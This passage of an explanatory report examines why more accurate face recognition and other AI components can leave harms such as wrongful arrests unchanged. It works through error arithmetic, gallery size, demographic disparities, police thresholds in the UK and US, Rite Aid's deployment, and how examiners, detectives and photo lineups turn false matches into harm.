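# Why more accurate AI components can leave a system's harms unchanged

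## What counts as a component, a system and a harm

Artificial intelligence usually reaches people through an organisation. A police force, a bank or an employer buys a model, connects it to a database, sets the score at which a result counts, and gives the results to staff who decide what to do with them. Laboratories test the model, but the people it is used on deal with the whole arrangement. For some fifteen years, engineers, lawyers and computer scientists have warned that a model can make fewer mistakes on its test while its use harms as many people as before.

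Face recognition software, for example, compares a photo of an unknown person with stored photos and scores how alike the faces are. In tests by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the error rate for finding a mug shot in a large collection of mug shots fell by a factor of five between 2020 and 2025, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026). In 2024 police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon, whom they suspected of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home. In a lawsuit described in ABC News's *Man sues law enforcement alleging AI facial recognition technology led to wrongful arrest* (2026), Dillon alleges that police ran "poor quality" surveillance images through face recognition software and got back his photo as "a 93% match". Prosecutors dropped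 the case after some weeks, but Dillon needed nearly a year to clear the arrest from his record. The sheriff's office that oversees the software replied that its results are never "matches", and that the arresting department's officer was wrong to find probable cause in a search result alone. If both accounts are right, greater accuracy on mug shots would have done little for Dillon, because the surveillance images were poor and nobody checked the lead.

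In this report, a *component* is one part that someone can test by itself, such as a face matcher or a résumé ranker. The *system* is the component together with its data, its settings, the people who use it, the rules they work under, the later steps in the process and the people affected. An *outcome* is what finally happens to a person, such as an arrest, a job offer, a loan or the removal of a post. A *harm* is an outcome that leaves someone worse off and that the organisation had no good reason to impose or allow. Most of the harms discussed here begin with an error, but an error causes harm only if it changes what happens to someone, and some harms occur without any error.

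### Errors, thresholds and precision

A component that sorts cases can make two kinds of error. It can flag a case it should not, which is a *false positive*, or miss a case it should flag, which is a *false negative*. Most components produce a score, and the *threshold* is the score above which a case counts as flagged. Raising the threshold reduces false positives but adds false negatives. The choice of threshold can matter as much as the software. The American Civil Liberties Union once ran members of Congress through Amazon's Rekognition at the default threshold of 80%, and the program matched 28 of them to mug shots of other people. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Amazon answered that it recommended 99% for police work. The union replied that a product with a dangerous default and little guidance is itself dangerous. Because their dispute was about a setting, this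 report treats the threshold as part of the system rather than the component.

Two more quantities connect error rates to what a user sees. The *base rate* is the share of all cases that truly are what the component looks for. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are correctly flagged. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021), in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, define it as true positives divided by all positives. Write *b* for the base rate, *m* for the false negative rate (the share of true cases that the component misses) and *f* for the false positive rate (the share of innocent cases that it flags). Correct flags then make up *b* × (1 − *m*) of all cases and wrong flags make up (1 − *b*) × *f*, so that

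precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

Consider a component that screens 100,000 cases with a base rate of 1%, a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 1%. It flags 900 of the 1,000 true cases and 990 of the 99,000 others, so its precision is 48%. If the base rate drops to 0.1% and the component stays the same, it flags 90 true cases and 999 others, and its precision falls to 8%. Halving the false positive rate would then raise precision to about 15%, which is a real gain, but about 85% of the flags would still be wrong.

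Accuracy is the share of all cases that the component gets right, and it does not show most of this. In the second example accuracy is 99%, but a component that never flagged anyone would score 99.9%. Accuracy also depends on who decided what "right" means. Cooper and Abrams (2021), in *Emergent Unfairness in Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Trade-Off Research*, point out that accuracy in machine learning mostly measures agreement with recorded labels. If lenders once labeled creditworthy Black applicants as likely defaulters, a model that reproduces those labels scores well and repeats the unfair treatment, so a higher score is not evidence of better decisions.

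### From errors to harmful outcomes

A simple piece of bookkeeping, this reference's own and not a published result, links the component to the outcome:

harmful outcomes = cases processed × share wrongly flagged × share of wrong flags acted on

The middle term is a share of all cases, so it equals (1 − *b*) × *f* in the notation above. Suppose an agency processes 100,000 cases, the component wrongly flags 1% of them, and staff act on 20% of the wrong flags. Then 200 people are harmed. Halving the component's error rate reduces that number to 100. If the agency responds by using the component on twice as many cases, 200 people are harmed again.

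| Situation | Cases processed | Share wrongly flagged | Share of wrong flags acted on | Harmful outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old component | 100,000 | 1% | 20% | 200 |
| Better component, nothing else changes | 100,000 | 0.5% | 20% | 100 |
| Better component, use doubles | 200,000 | 0.5% | 20% | 200 |
| Better component, staff check half as well | 100,000 | 0.5% | 40% | 200 |

Growth in use is the most obvious reason a more accurate component may not reduce a system's total harm. The Federation of American Scientists notes that more accurate systems may spread more widely and so produce more errors in total. A fivefold growth in searches would cancel a fivefold fall in the error rate, such as NIST measured on mug shots. Even if the total is unchanged, the risk in each case has still halved, and the extra 100,000 cases may have brought benefits or replaced a cruder method that would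 have harmed more people. Whether the growth was worthwhile is therefore a separate question from whether the harm fell.

The last row of the table covers what happens after the component produces its output. Staff who hear that the software has improved may stop checking it and act on a larger share of its errors, which cancels out the lower error rate. Changing one term of the identity can therefore change another. Something similar can happen even when users are as careful as before. *Disciplining Deliberation* (Fazelpour, 2024), a philosophical study of trade-offs in machine learning, describes model updates that raise accuracy overall but lower it on the cases where users had learned, with good reason, to rely on the model. Users continue to trust it in those cases, and the human and the model together can do worse than before.

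Sometimes most of a harm comes from something other than the component's errors. Suppose 1,000 people a year suffer a harm, only 200 of them because of a wrong flag. Halving the errors would reduce the total to 900, and eliminating them would leave 800. *POTs* (Kulynych, Troncoso and colleagues, 2018) gives a hypothetical case from policing. A program that sends out patrols has the same false alarm rate in every district, so it passes a common test of fairness. Minority residents may still face too many patrols, because equal error rates don't limit how many patrols each district gets.

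Finally, the gain may go to people who were not being harmed. The 1% error rate in the example is an average over all cases. Suppose 80,000 of the cases have sharp photos, and the old component wrongly flags 600 of them. The other 20,000 have blurred photos, and it wrongly flags 400 of those. Staff quickly spot the mistakes in sharp photos and act on none of them, but they act on half of the mistakes in blurred ones, so 200 people are harmed. A new component cuts the wrong flags among sharp photos from 600 to 100 but makes no difference to blurred ones. The overall error rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, but 200 people are still harmed.

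The numbers are invented, but the pattern has a basis in the tests. The Federation of American Scientists reports that NIST measures progress mainly on good photos, while the known wrongful arrests often began with poor surveillance images. The system that did best on mug shots missed about one true match in 500 on those photos, but about one in 30 when matching kiosk photos to visa photos, and kiosk photos are still easier to match than street camera images.

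This calculation covers only harms that start with a false positive. For false negatives, one would multiply the number of cases processed by the share wrongly missed and by the share of those misses that nobody catches later. The calculation also counts a night in a cell and a year in prison as one harmful outcome each, so severity has to be accounted for separately.

### Where the idea comes from

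Safety engineers encountered this problem before people worried about résumé rankers. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) rejects the belief that accidents will not occur if the parts do not fail. Reliability and safety are different properties, and neither implies the other. She defines reliability as the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, and safety as the absence of accidents, which are events that involve an unplanned and unacceptable loss.

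Leveson's main illustration is the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's legs gave off spurious signals when they unfolded during descent, as expected. The programmers had assumed that such signals meant touchdown, so the landing software shut off the engines and the craft fell to the surface. The legs and the software had both met their requirements, so making either more reliable would have changed nothing. The designers had not considered how the two would interact. Leveson also gives the converse case, in which operators who ignore the prescribed procedure are, strictly speaking, unreliable but have sometimes prevented an accident by doing so.

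In MIT News' *Q&A with Nancy Leveson*, Leveson says that in complex systems, very reliable components "will have only minor impact on accidents". This is an expert's judgement about engineered systems full of software, and applying it to banks and police forces requires further evidence. She grants that the older view suited simpler electromechanical machines, and parts do still break. The lander's software had not failed, but whether a face matcher that returns the wrong man has failed depends on its specification. If its job is to list similar faces for an officer to investigate, as the sheriff's office in Dillon's case describes it, then it did its job. The danger lay in treating a list of similar faces as a reason to arrest.

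*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) makes a related argument about machine learning. It identifies a "framing trap" in research that defines fairness mathematically and builds models to satisfy the definition. The trap is the failure to model the whole system over which a social criterion such as fairness is supposed to hold. The paper's example is the risk score that many American courts use before trial. The model predicts whether a defendant will miss a hearing, but the defendant is affected by the judge's decision to order release, bail or detention, and judges follow the scores unevenly. A fairness guarantee for the tool's output therefore doesn't guarantee fair decisions by the court. Suppose a tool recommends detention for 30 of every 100 defendants in each of two groups, and a judge overrules ten of those recommendations in one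 group and none in the other. The court then detains 20 from one group and 30 from the other, even though the tool treated the groups equally.

In a review of 310 articles, Dolata and colleagues found the same habit, which they describe as a "component-independence assumption". Researchers improve and test a single classifier and assume that the result will hold once it is connected to the rest of the system. Drawing on earlier work, they argue that fair components do not guarantee a fair system. Fazelpour adds that some methods lower a model's own accuracy but raise the combined accuracy of the model and its users, for instance by making the model perform well where its users perform poorly.

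All of this establishes that a better component can fail to produce a better outcome. An argument about what is possible cannot show how often that happens.

### What a case has to show

A case therefore has to meet four conditions to count as good evidence that a better component failed to benefit people. First, somebody measured the improvement in the component. Second, somebody measured the outcome itself, not a stand-in such as the number of flags. Third, somebody compared that outcome with what would have happened without the better component, for similar people in similar circumstances. Fourth, there is some evidence that an identified mechanism, such as growth in use or a change in how staff respond, was at work. Claims of success have to meet the same conditions.

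Few cases meet all four, and which ones a case meets depends largely on the kind of study. In an experiment, researchers assign the better component to some cases or offices at random, so a later difference in outcomes is probably due to the component, but people in a trial may not behave as they do in ordinary use. A before-and-after study compares a real system before and after a change, but crime, staffing or the economy may also have changed, and any of these can look like an effect of the change or hide one. In a simulation, researchers run a component on recorded or invented cases and assume how people will respond, so the results can be exact about a mechanism and quite wrong about its size. An argument, including the arithmetic above, shows what follows from its premises. An accident inquiry can establish the mechanism of one loss in great detail but provides almost no evidence of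 how common it is.

Dillon's arrest is a single case of that last sort, and the inquiry is still before a court. The arrest and the dropped charge are on record, but nobody has shown that the software used in his case had improved. The account of how officers used it comes largely from one side's complaint. We also can't know whether police without the software would have found the right man, another wrong one or nobody.

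## How the photo database changes face recognition errors

Robert Dillon's photo came up in a database search, which is a harder task than the face recognition on a phone. A phone does verification, or one-to-one matching: it compares the face in front of its camera with one stored face to check whether they show the same person. In identification, or one-to-many search, the software compares a photo of an unknown person, the *probe*, with a database of known faces, the *gallery*. Depending on its settings, it reports no match, names one person, or returns a *candidate list*, a ranked set of gallery photos for a person to review.

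The *false match rate* is the chance that the software mistakes photos of two different people for photos of the same person. Verification compares only one pair of photos, but a search compares a photo with every photo in the gallery and can make this mistake each time. The number of innocent people a search picks out therefore depends on how many photos the gallery holds and whose they are, and the software's maker usually doesn't decide either.

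### What the NIST tests show

The fivefold fall in NIST's mug shot errors was in search, but verification has also improved quickly. The Federation of American Scientists reports that the best verification error on good frontal photos in NIST's tests fell by a factor of three between 2020 and 2025. In January 2025, the best system wrongly accepted about one in 33,000 pairs of photos of different people and wrongly rejected a little more than one in 800 pairs of the same person. In searches of a database of 1.6 million mug shots, the best system missed about one true match in 2,000 and gave a false match in about one search in 300.

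Vendors' software has kept improving since then. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), whose software the British government has chosen for its police, says it came first in NIST's search of 12 million mug shots. It also says its software made over 40% fewer errors on visa and border photos than its 2025 entry. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST 1:N results show face recognition accuracy race is tightening* that the gaps between vendors are also narrowing.

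Differences in error rates between groups of people have been harder to reduce. To measure them, NIST compares photos of different people who share a sex, an age group and a region of birth, which makes them harder to tell apart than people picked at random. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the top matcher in March 2025 falsely matched about one in 15,000 pairs of Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, and about one in 50 pairs of West African women over 65. Across the ten best matchers, the false match rate was on average 23 times higher for West Africans than for Eastern Europeans, and 4.6 times higher for women than for men. The disparities persisted in September 2026, according to *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026).

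The most extreme ratios may be unreliable, because estimates for narrow groups rest on few photos and a visa photo filed under the wrong name can look like a false match. The chief scientist of one vendor told the Federation's researchers that in practice the difference between racial groups is a factor of about 1.5. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes false matches mainly to the resemblance between faces, not to bad photography, since similar faces mislead the software even on flawless photos. It adds that training data with too few faces from one group can contribute. Some vendors have cut the ratio between groups within two or three years. Others have not, and for some the ratio grew while their total errors fell.

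### How errors grow with the gallery

Suppose the false match rate is *p* and the gallery holds *N* photos, none of them of the person in the probe. Each comparison avoids a false match with probability 1 − *p*. If the comparisons are independent, all *N* of them avoid one with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance of at least one false match is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

When *N* × *p* is small, *P* is roughly *N* × *p*, so doubling the gallery roughly doubles the risk. A false match rate of one in 33,000 is reasonable for checking a passport, but in a gallery of a million photos it would produce about 30 false matches per search. A search therefore needs a much stricter threshold. In NIST's mug shot test, one false match in 300 searches of 1.6 million photos implies a false match rate of about one in 500 million per comparison.

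This formula gives every pair of people the same risk. In fact software confuses two people of the same sex or ethnic background more often than two people who differ. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, therefore divide the gallery by group. For a probe from group X,

*P*(X) = 1 − (1 − *p*<sub>XX</sub>)^*N*<sub>X</sub> × (1 − *p*<sub>XY</sub>)^*N*<sub>Y</sub>

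where *N*<sub>X</sub> and *N*<sub>Y</sub> are the numbers of gallery photos from each group, *p*<sub>XX</sub> is the false match rate between two people from X, and *p*<sub>XY</sub> is the rate between someone from X and someone from Y. Each further group adds another factor.

Suppose a gallery has one million photos, 90% from group X and 10% from group Y, and the matcher's false match rate is one in a million within either group and one in ten million between them. In one-to-one verification, this matcher treats the groups equally. In a search of the gallery, someone from X is compared with 900,000 photos at the higher rate and 100,000 at the lower one, which gives 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 expected false matches and a 60% chance of at least one. Someone from Y can expect 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19 false matches and has a 17% chance of at least one.

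| Situation | Chance of a false match, group X | Chance of a false match, group Y | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original matcher, 1 million photos | 60% | 17% | 3.5 |
| Matcher ten times better, 1 million photos | 8.7% | 1.9% | 4.6 |
| Matcher ten times better, 10 million photos | 60% | 17% | 3.5 |

The better matcher reduces errors for both groups and shrinks the gap between them from about 42 percentage points to about 7, but the ratio between their error rates grows. With the old matcher, many searches for people from X produced two or more false matches, and the formula counts each such search only once. As false matches become rarer, fewer searches produce more than one, so the ratio approaches that of the expected numbers of false matches, 0.91 to 0.19, or 4.8. If an organisation responds to the better matcher by adding ten times as many photos in the same proportions, the error rates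 return to their original levels.

Drozdowski and his co-authors checked their formula on MORPH, an academic face database, using passport-style photos of about 13,000 people and the open-source matcher ArcFace. In verification, the matcher confused two women almost four times as often as two men, and it confused a woman with a man about a tenth as often as two people of the same sex. When the gallery held equal numbers of women and men, women also had a higher risk of being wrongly matched in searches. When women made up 75% or 90% of the gallery, their risk rose steeply as the gallery grew, while men's rose slowly. With 75% men, the two risks were nearly the same. With 90% men, men had the higher risk, even though the matcher was much better at telling men apart.

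The formula overestimated the risks somewhat but predicted the ratios between the groups closely. One likely reason for the overestimate is that comparisons are not independent. A face that resembles one stranger in the gallery tends to resemble others. The experiment covered one matcher, two groups and tidy photos. NIST agrees that a gallery with many people from an affected group magnifies the differences seen in verification, but warns that some search programs do not compare the probe with each photo in turn. The formula does not fit those programs, and only separate search tests can measure their errors.

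### Searches without a threshold

The discussion so far assumes that the software reports only matches that score above a threshold. An investigator can also set the threshold to zero, so that every search returns a list of the most similar faces in the gallery, however weak the resemblance. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) calls this setting "investigation", as opposed to "identification". If the culprit is not in the gallery, everyone on the list is innocent, including the person ranked first.

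A higher benchmark score cannot fix the errors that occur when the culprit is missing from the gallery, because the usual score measures how often the right person ranks first in searches where that person is present. If the culprit is in the gallery in 60% of cases, even a perfect matcher will rank the wrong person first in the other 40%. A better matcher may make matters worse for the person it names, because it finds a closer lookalike among millions of faces. The remedy is a similarity threshold below which the search returns no match, but a threshold also discards some true matches, particularly those from poor photos.

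### The UK Police National Database

British police have had to make this choice. Forces across the UK share an intelligence system, the Police National Database, and can search its roughly 19 million custody photos. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the face recognition software, police run about 25,000 searches a month, typically with stills from CCTV, phones or doorbell cameras. A trained operator reviews the results, and an investigating officer is supposed to check any match and look for other evidence.

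Those tests used version 5.5 of Cognitec's face recognition software, which was released in 2020. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* points out that Cognitec had reached version 5.9 by the time the government published the tests in December 2025. The police had therefore never received some of the improvements shown in NIST's tables.

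The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes the test. The laboratory searched for 401 volunteers in a gallery of about 180,000 custody photos, with equal numbers of Asian, Black and white people and of women and men. When the volunteer was in the gallery and there was no threshold, the right photo came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. The laboratory then applied various thresholds and ran 3,914 searches for people who were not in the gallery.

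| Threshold | True match found | False match, all absent people | False match, absent Black women | False match, absent white women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 14.9% |

In such searches, the people at risk are those in the gallery, who may become suspects, and most false candidates belong to the same demographic group as the probe. The laboratory also estimated that if the people police searched for were demographically similar to those they arrest, Black women would be about 1% of the probes but 9% of the false first candidates at a threshold of 0.70.

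Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024. Wilding and Boffey describe the chiefs' response in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, drawing on documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. The council ordered a higher threshold that greatly reduced the bias, then reversed the order the following month after forces complained of losing leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that produced a potential match from 56% to 14%.

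Neither the council nor the Home Office would tell the reporters which threshold police now use. The Home Office says that at the operational setting, the software finds a true match, if there is one, in over 99% of searches. On the laboratory's photos, the software reached that rate at a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, where at least one in ten searches for Black women who were not in the database gave a false match.

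It is unclear how many of the lost leads pointed to real suspects. On the laboratory's photos, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 removed only about 7% of the true matches, which would suggest that most of the lost leads pointed to innocent people. But blurred CCTV images get lower scores even when the match is right, so the stricter threshold may also have lost the police many real suspects. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, according to the council's documents, but nobody knows how many people police questioned after a wrong match. In January 2026 police wrongly arrested an Asian man in a case that involved this kind of search, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office.

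The ratio between the groups' risks may also be smaller in the real database than the laboratory measured. The database is about a hundred times larger than the test gallery, and nobody has balanced it. If the people in it resemble those police arrest, about 1% of its photos show Black women and about 69% show white men. It would then hold some six times as many photos of Black women as the test gallery, and over 400 times as many of white men. More photos of a group create more chances of a false match for its members. At a given threshold, everyone's risk would therefore be higher than in the test, but white men's would have risen most, as men's did in the MORPH experiment.

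The Home Office has bought a replacement from Idemia, which did better on the same photos. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025) reports that the right photo came first in all 3,513 searches. The lowest score for a true match was above the highest score for a false one, so any threshold between 3,052 and 3,981 on Idemia's own scale gave no errors for any group. With Cognitec's software, a threshold strict enough to eliminate false matches also lost 8% of the true ones. A better matcher therefore loses fewer true matches at a strict threshold, and that loss was what police forces objected to in 2024.

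At settings below 3,052, false matches reappear. At a setting where the overall false match rate was 5%, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.2% for white women, although with so few volunteers only the difference between age groups was statistically significant. The error-free range may also be narrower when police use the system, or may not exist at all. The laboratory made about 700 million comparisons in its searches for absent people. Police make that many in about 37 searches of 19 million photos, often with much worse probes. They run 25,000 searches a month, so in at least one of them a stranger will probably score higher than any did in the test.

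As of December 2025, the Home Office planned to try the new software in operation early in 2026 and had asked the police inspectorate to examine how forces handle the searches. These plans do not show whether forces had switched by late 2026. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of the Idemia test says that the settings will draw on the laboratory's evidence and that the service's fairness will be monitored, but it lets the police decide on later changes, including to the threshold, as "a matter of operational policy". Forces that want more leads could again ask for a lower threshold.

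### Rite Aid

The American pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. The system compared every customer who walked in with a gallery of suspects, so a false match meant that a customer was mistaken for a suspect. The Federation of American Scientists recounts that employees in hundreds of stores followed, confronted or searched customers because of an alert, expelled some and called the police on others. One of the customers they searched was an 11-year-old girl.

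Rite Aid's photos were partly at fault. The company enrolled low-quality images and did not enforce the image standards that the software needed. A blurred photo in the database lacks the detail that would rule out a stranger, particularly when the image being compared with it is also blurred. NIST's tests could not have exposed this problem, because NIST does not test software on the databases that vendors' customers use.

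Rite Aid had also installed the system mainly in neighbourhoods with disproportionately few white residents. Even equal error rates would have left the burden uneven, as with the police patrols in the earlier hypothetical case. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, found higher rates of false positives in stores that served mostly Black and Asian communities.

The commission also found that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before or after installing it, had not tracked false alerts or what employees did about them, and had not warned staff that an alert could be wrong. It banned the company from using face recognition in its stores for five years. A better matcher would probably have prevented some of these confrontations, but nobody can say how many because Rite Aid never measured its errors. It would not have changed where Rite Aid put its cameras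 or whether the company taught employees to question alerts.

### Small galleries and strict thresholds

If the gallery and the number of searches stay the same, a more accurate matcher reduces false matches roughly in proportion to its improvement. In the worked example, someone from group X who is searched against a gallery of 1,000 photos from the same group has a 0.1% chance of a false match, and a matcher ten times better reduces it to 0.01%. The ratio between groups also matters less when errors are this rare. The Federation of American Scientists notes that if a system errs once in a billion searches for one group and twice in a billion for another, both error rates may be too low to matter.

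The best real example is live face recognition in London, where police cameras scan passers-by and compare them with a watchlist of wanted people. The watchlist is far smaller than a national custody database, and the police delete the images of people who do not match. POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were correct, and that they led to 962 arrests. The match threshold was 0.6, which cannot be compared with thresholds on Cognitec's or Idemia's scale. The false positive rate was 0.0003% of faces, which implies about 3.3 million scans. Only about one face in 1,600 belonged to someone on the list. Most detectors would produce mainly false alarms at that base rate, but 99.5% of these alerts were correct.

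Part of this result is due to the software itself. *Operational testing of facial recognition technology*, a summary of earlier tests for the Metropolitan and South Wales forces, reports that live recognition has settings with no statistically significant difference between demographic groups. But the London figures cover the matcher, watchlist and threshold together and include no comparison with an older matcher on the same streets, so they cannot show how much each contributed. They also do not show how many of the ten false alerts led to a stop. Shaun Thompson, an anti-knife-crime campaigner who is suing the Metropolitan Police, says officers held him for 30 minutes after a false match, until he had proved who he was.

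A newer trial on London's railways had a similarly low error rate but achieved much less. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that police spent £320,000 and scanned more than 500,000 faces. The system made one false match, and no arrests resulted directly from it. London is expanding live recognition anyway, and the government plans 40 more camera vans for forces across England and Wales. At the Metropolitan Police's 2024–25 rate, every further million faces scanned would produce about three false alerts.

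## From a face match to an arrest

A false match harms nobody until someone acts on it. Several people could notice the mistake before then: the officer who chooses the probe image, the examiner who reviews the candidate list, the detective who looks for other evidence, the witness who views a photo lineup and, often, a judge who signs a warrant. Together they determine what share of false matches leads to harm.

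### The probe

An officer can decline to search a photo that is too poor. A blurred image, or one with several faces in it, gives the software little usable information, but a search without a threshold still returns a full candidate list. In November 2026 HMICFRS, the inspectorate of police in England and Wales, published a report on searches of stored images. Auditors found that users had uploaded both kinds of photo, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's coverage. The problem of "poor quality" images, which Robert Dillon complained about in Florida, therefore also occurs elsewhere.

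### The examiner

A reviewer then looks through the candidate list and picks someone or rejects everyone. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) reports the first published test of how well people do this with lists from a working system. Australia's passport office used Cognitec's software to catch people who applied for a passport under a second name. For each applicant, the software searched more than a million passport photos and returned the eight most similar faces. Half of the lists in the experiment contained an older photo of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to choose a face or answer that none matched.

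Passport officers who checked such lists daily at work were right 48.1% of the time, and untrained people 47.6%. Because half of the lists contained no match, someone who rejected every list would have scored 50%. Officers with many years in the job did no better than new ones. A group of seven specialist examiners reached 69.1%. They missed the right face as often as everyone else but picked fewer wrong ones, which protects innocent people.

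Seven examiners are too few to show what specialists in general can do, and nobody knows whether they did better because of training or talent. The task also differed from police work. Photos of the same adult were almost ten years apart on average, and a third of the applicants were children, whose faces change quickly. But passport photos are sharp and evenly lit, unlike most stills from street cameras. White and colleagues concluded that reviewers' errors could halve the accuracy that the software's benchmark scores suggest.

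Police examiners may face much longer lists. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Heyer and colleagues in which Australian government examiners worked with lists of 10, 50 and 100 faces. On longer lists, they chose the wrong person more often and found the right one less often. After a theft from a Detroit shop, the state police searched about 49 million photos and got a list of 243 candidates. The examiner chose the ninth, Robert Williams, and Detroit police later arrested him. The software had ranked eight other faces as more similar to the thief's, so the choice of Williams was the examiner's error as well as the software's.

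A more accurate matcher can make the examiner's work harder. In *Are contemporary facial recognition algorithms making human facial comparison performance worse?* (2024), Clothier and colleagues compared candidate lists from older matchers with lists from newer, more accurate ones. According to Argueta and colleagues' summary, the newer matchers' lists contained strangers who were harder to tell from the person in the probe image. Reviewers using those lists found the right person less often when he was on the list and wrongly picked someone more often when he was not.

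Police may still make more correct identifications with the newer software, because a better matcher also puts the right person on more lists, and that gain may outweigh the reviewers' extra mistakes. But there is no such gain when the culprit is missing from the gallery. As an invented example, suppose that happens in 400 of 1,000 searches, and examiners wrongly pick someone from 40% of those lists, producing 160 innocent suspects. If closer lookalikes raise the error rate to 50%, the number rises to 200, even though the new matcher would score higher on a benchmark.

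Many people have several photos in a police gallery, so examiners could also check how a candidate's other photos rank, which is easy to overlook. If only one of them ranks near the top, the resemblance may be an accident of that picture. Argueta and colleagues cite research suggesting that this pattern can indicate that the person in the probe is not in the gallery.

### How the matcher's answer affects the reviewer

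In the passport experiment, participants saw a list without any verdict from the software. An examiner who knows which face the software ranked first is also subject to *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking.

Carragher and Hancock (2022), in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, measured how people use such a suggestion. They asked volunteers in Britain whether pairs of photos showed the same person. Each volunteer judged 84 pairs alone and then 84 more, and some saw the computer's answer for each pair in the second set. The researchers told this group that the computer was right 97.6% of the time and to correct it when they thought it was wrong.

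With this help, the volunteers' accuracy rose from 75.5% to 83.5%, while a control group without help stayed at 75%. But a volunteer who had copied all the matcher's answers would have scored 97.6%. The matcher was wrong on only two of the 84 pairs, so most of the volunteers' remaining errors came from rejecting its correct answers. They also did not reliably catch its mistakes. When it wrongly matched two different people, accuracy on those pairs fell by about 15 percentage points.

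Only two pairs in the test involved that mistake, so the size of the fall is uncertain. The researchers therefore ran a later experiment with a less accurate matcher and chose its errors themselves. One group of volunteers received wrong answers on pairs that people usually find hard, and another received them on pairs that at least about nine in ten people had judged correctly on their own. The wrong answers lowered people's accuracy even on the easy pairs.

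| Matcher's accuracy | People alone | The same people with the matcher |
|---|---|---|
| 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| 97.6%, with a similarity score shown | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| 90.5%, wrong on easy pairs | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| 90.5%, wrong on hard pairs | 76.5% | 83.1% |

In the table, the more accurate matcher made a quarter as many errors as the less accurate one, but people who saw only a matcher's verdict did about equally well with either one. This comparison is rough because each experiment had different volunteers. The group that also saw a similarity score did somewhat better, but Carragher and Hancock found no reliable benefit from the score.

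A matcher that was right only 55% of the time left the volunteers' accuracy unchanged, even when nobody had told them how poor it was, so they were not following it blindly. Automation bias is therefore only part of the problem. People have a general sense of whether a matcher is good but little idea of when it is wrong, and a safeguard against false arrests depends on their knowing when it is wrong. However, these were online volunteers judging single pairs of faces, and trained examiners might do better.

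Another person's verdict can also sway a reviewer. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) showed 376 volunteers a verdict on two faces, then asked them to rate how similar the faces were. Ratings moved towards the verdict whether the volunteers believed it came from a computer or a person. A second examiner who knows the first one's choice is therefore a weaker check than one who doesn't. In a later experiment, *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, face masks made reviewers less accurate and more dependent on the software's verdict, but no less confident. Blurred images also hide parts of a face, and if they have the same effect, reviewers will rely on the software most when it is least reliable.

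### The detective

The detective can find out things that no photo contains, such as where the suspect was when the crime happened. British police and the Florida sheriff's office in Dillon's case officially say that a match is only a lead to investigate. But Bot Mutiny reports that, according to HMICFRS, some British investigators did not know this, and some acted on possible matches without enough further enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied heavily on a match, which led to what the inspectors call "inappropriate investigative action". The inspectors' findings do not establish how often this happens.

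Porcha Woodruff's arrest in Detroit shows what an enquiry might have found. Police investigating a carjacking ran a search on an image from surveillance video, and it returned an old booking photo of her. Argueta and colleagues recount that she was eight months pregnant at the time of the crime and that the victim had not mentioned a pregnancy when describing the culprit. A visit before the arrest could have revealed the discrepancy. Instead, the police put an old driving licence photo of her in a lineup, although a newer one existed, and the victim picked her. A court later dismissed the charges. Woodruff sued the Detroit police and lost in 2025.

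Dillon lived more than 300 miles from the restaurant where the crime took place. That distance was a reason to look for evidence that he had made the trip, though it did not prove him innocent. Such checks are more important now that software can search faces across a whole state or country. Detectives once found most suspects through a connection to the victim or the place, but a person whom software picks from millions of photos may have no connection to either.

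### The photo lineup

American police usually show a witness six photos: one of the suspect and five of *fillers*, people they know to be innocent. A witness who remembers nothing and guesses will pick the suspect only one time in six, so a pick counts as evidence. This assumes that an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do. A face search undermines that assumption because it selects the suspect for his resemblance to the culprit.

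Argueta and colleagues tested how much this matters. They recruited 104 students at the University of Notre Dame as witnesses and took photos of eight men to serve as culprits. Each student studied a photo of one culprit, then sorted eight other photos by whether they showed him, continuing until the sorting was correct. After a one-minute break, the student saw six lineup photos one at a time and said whether each one showed the same man.

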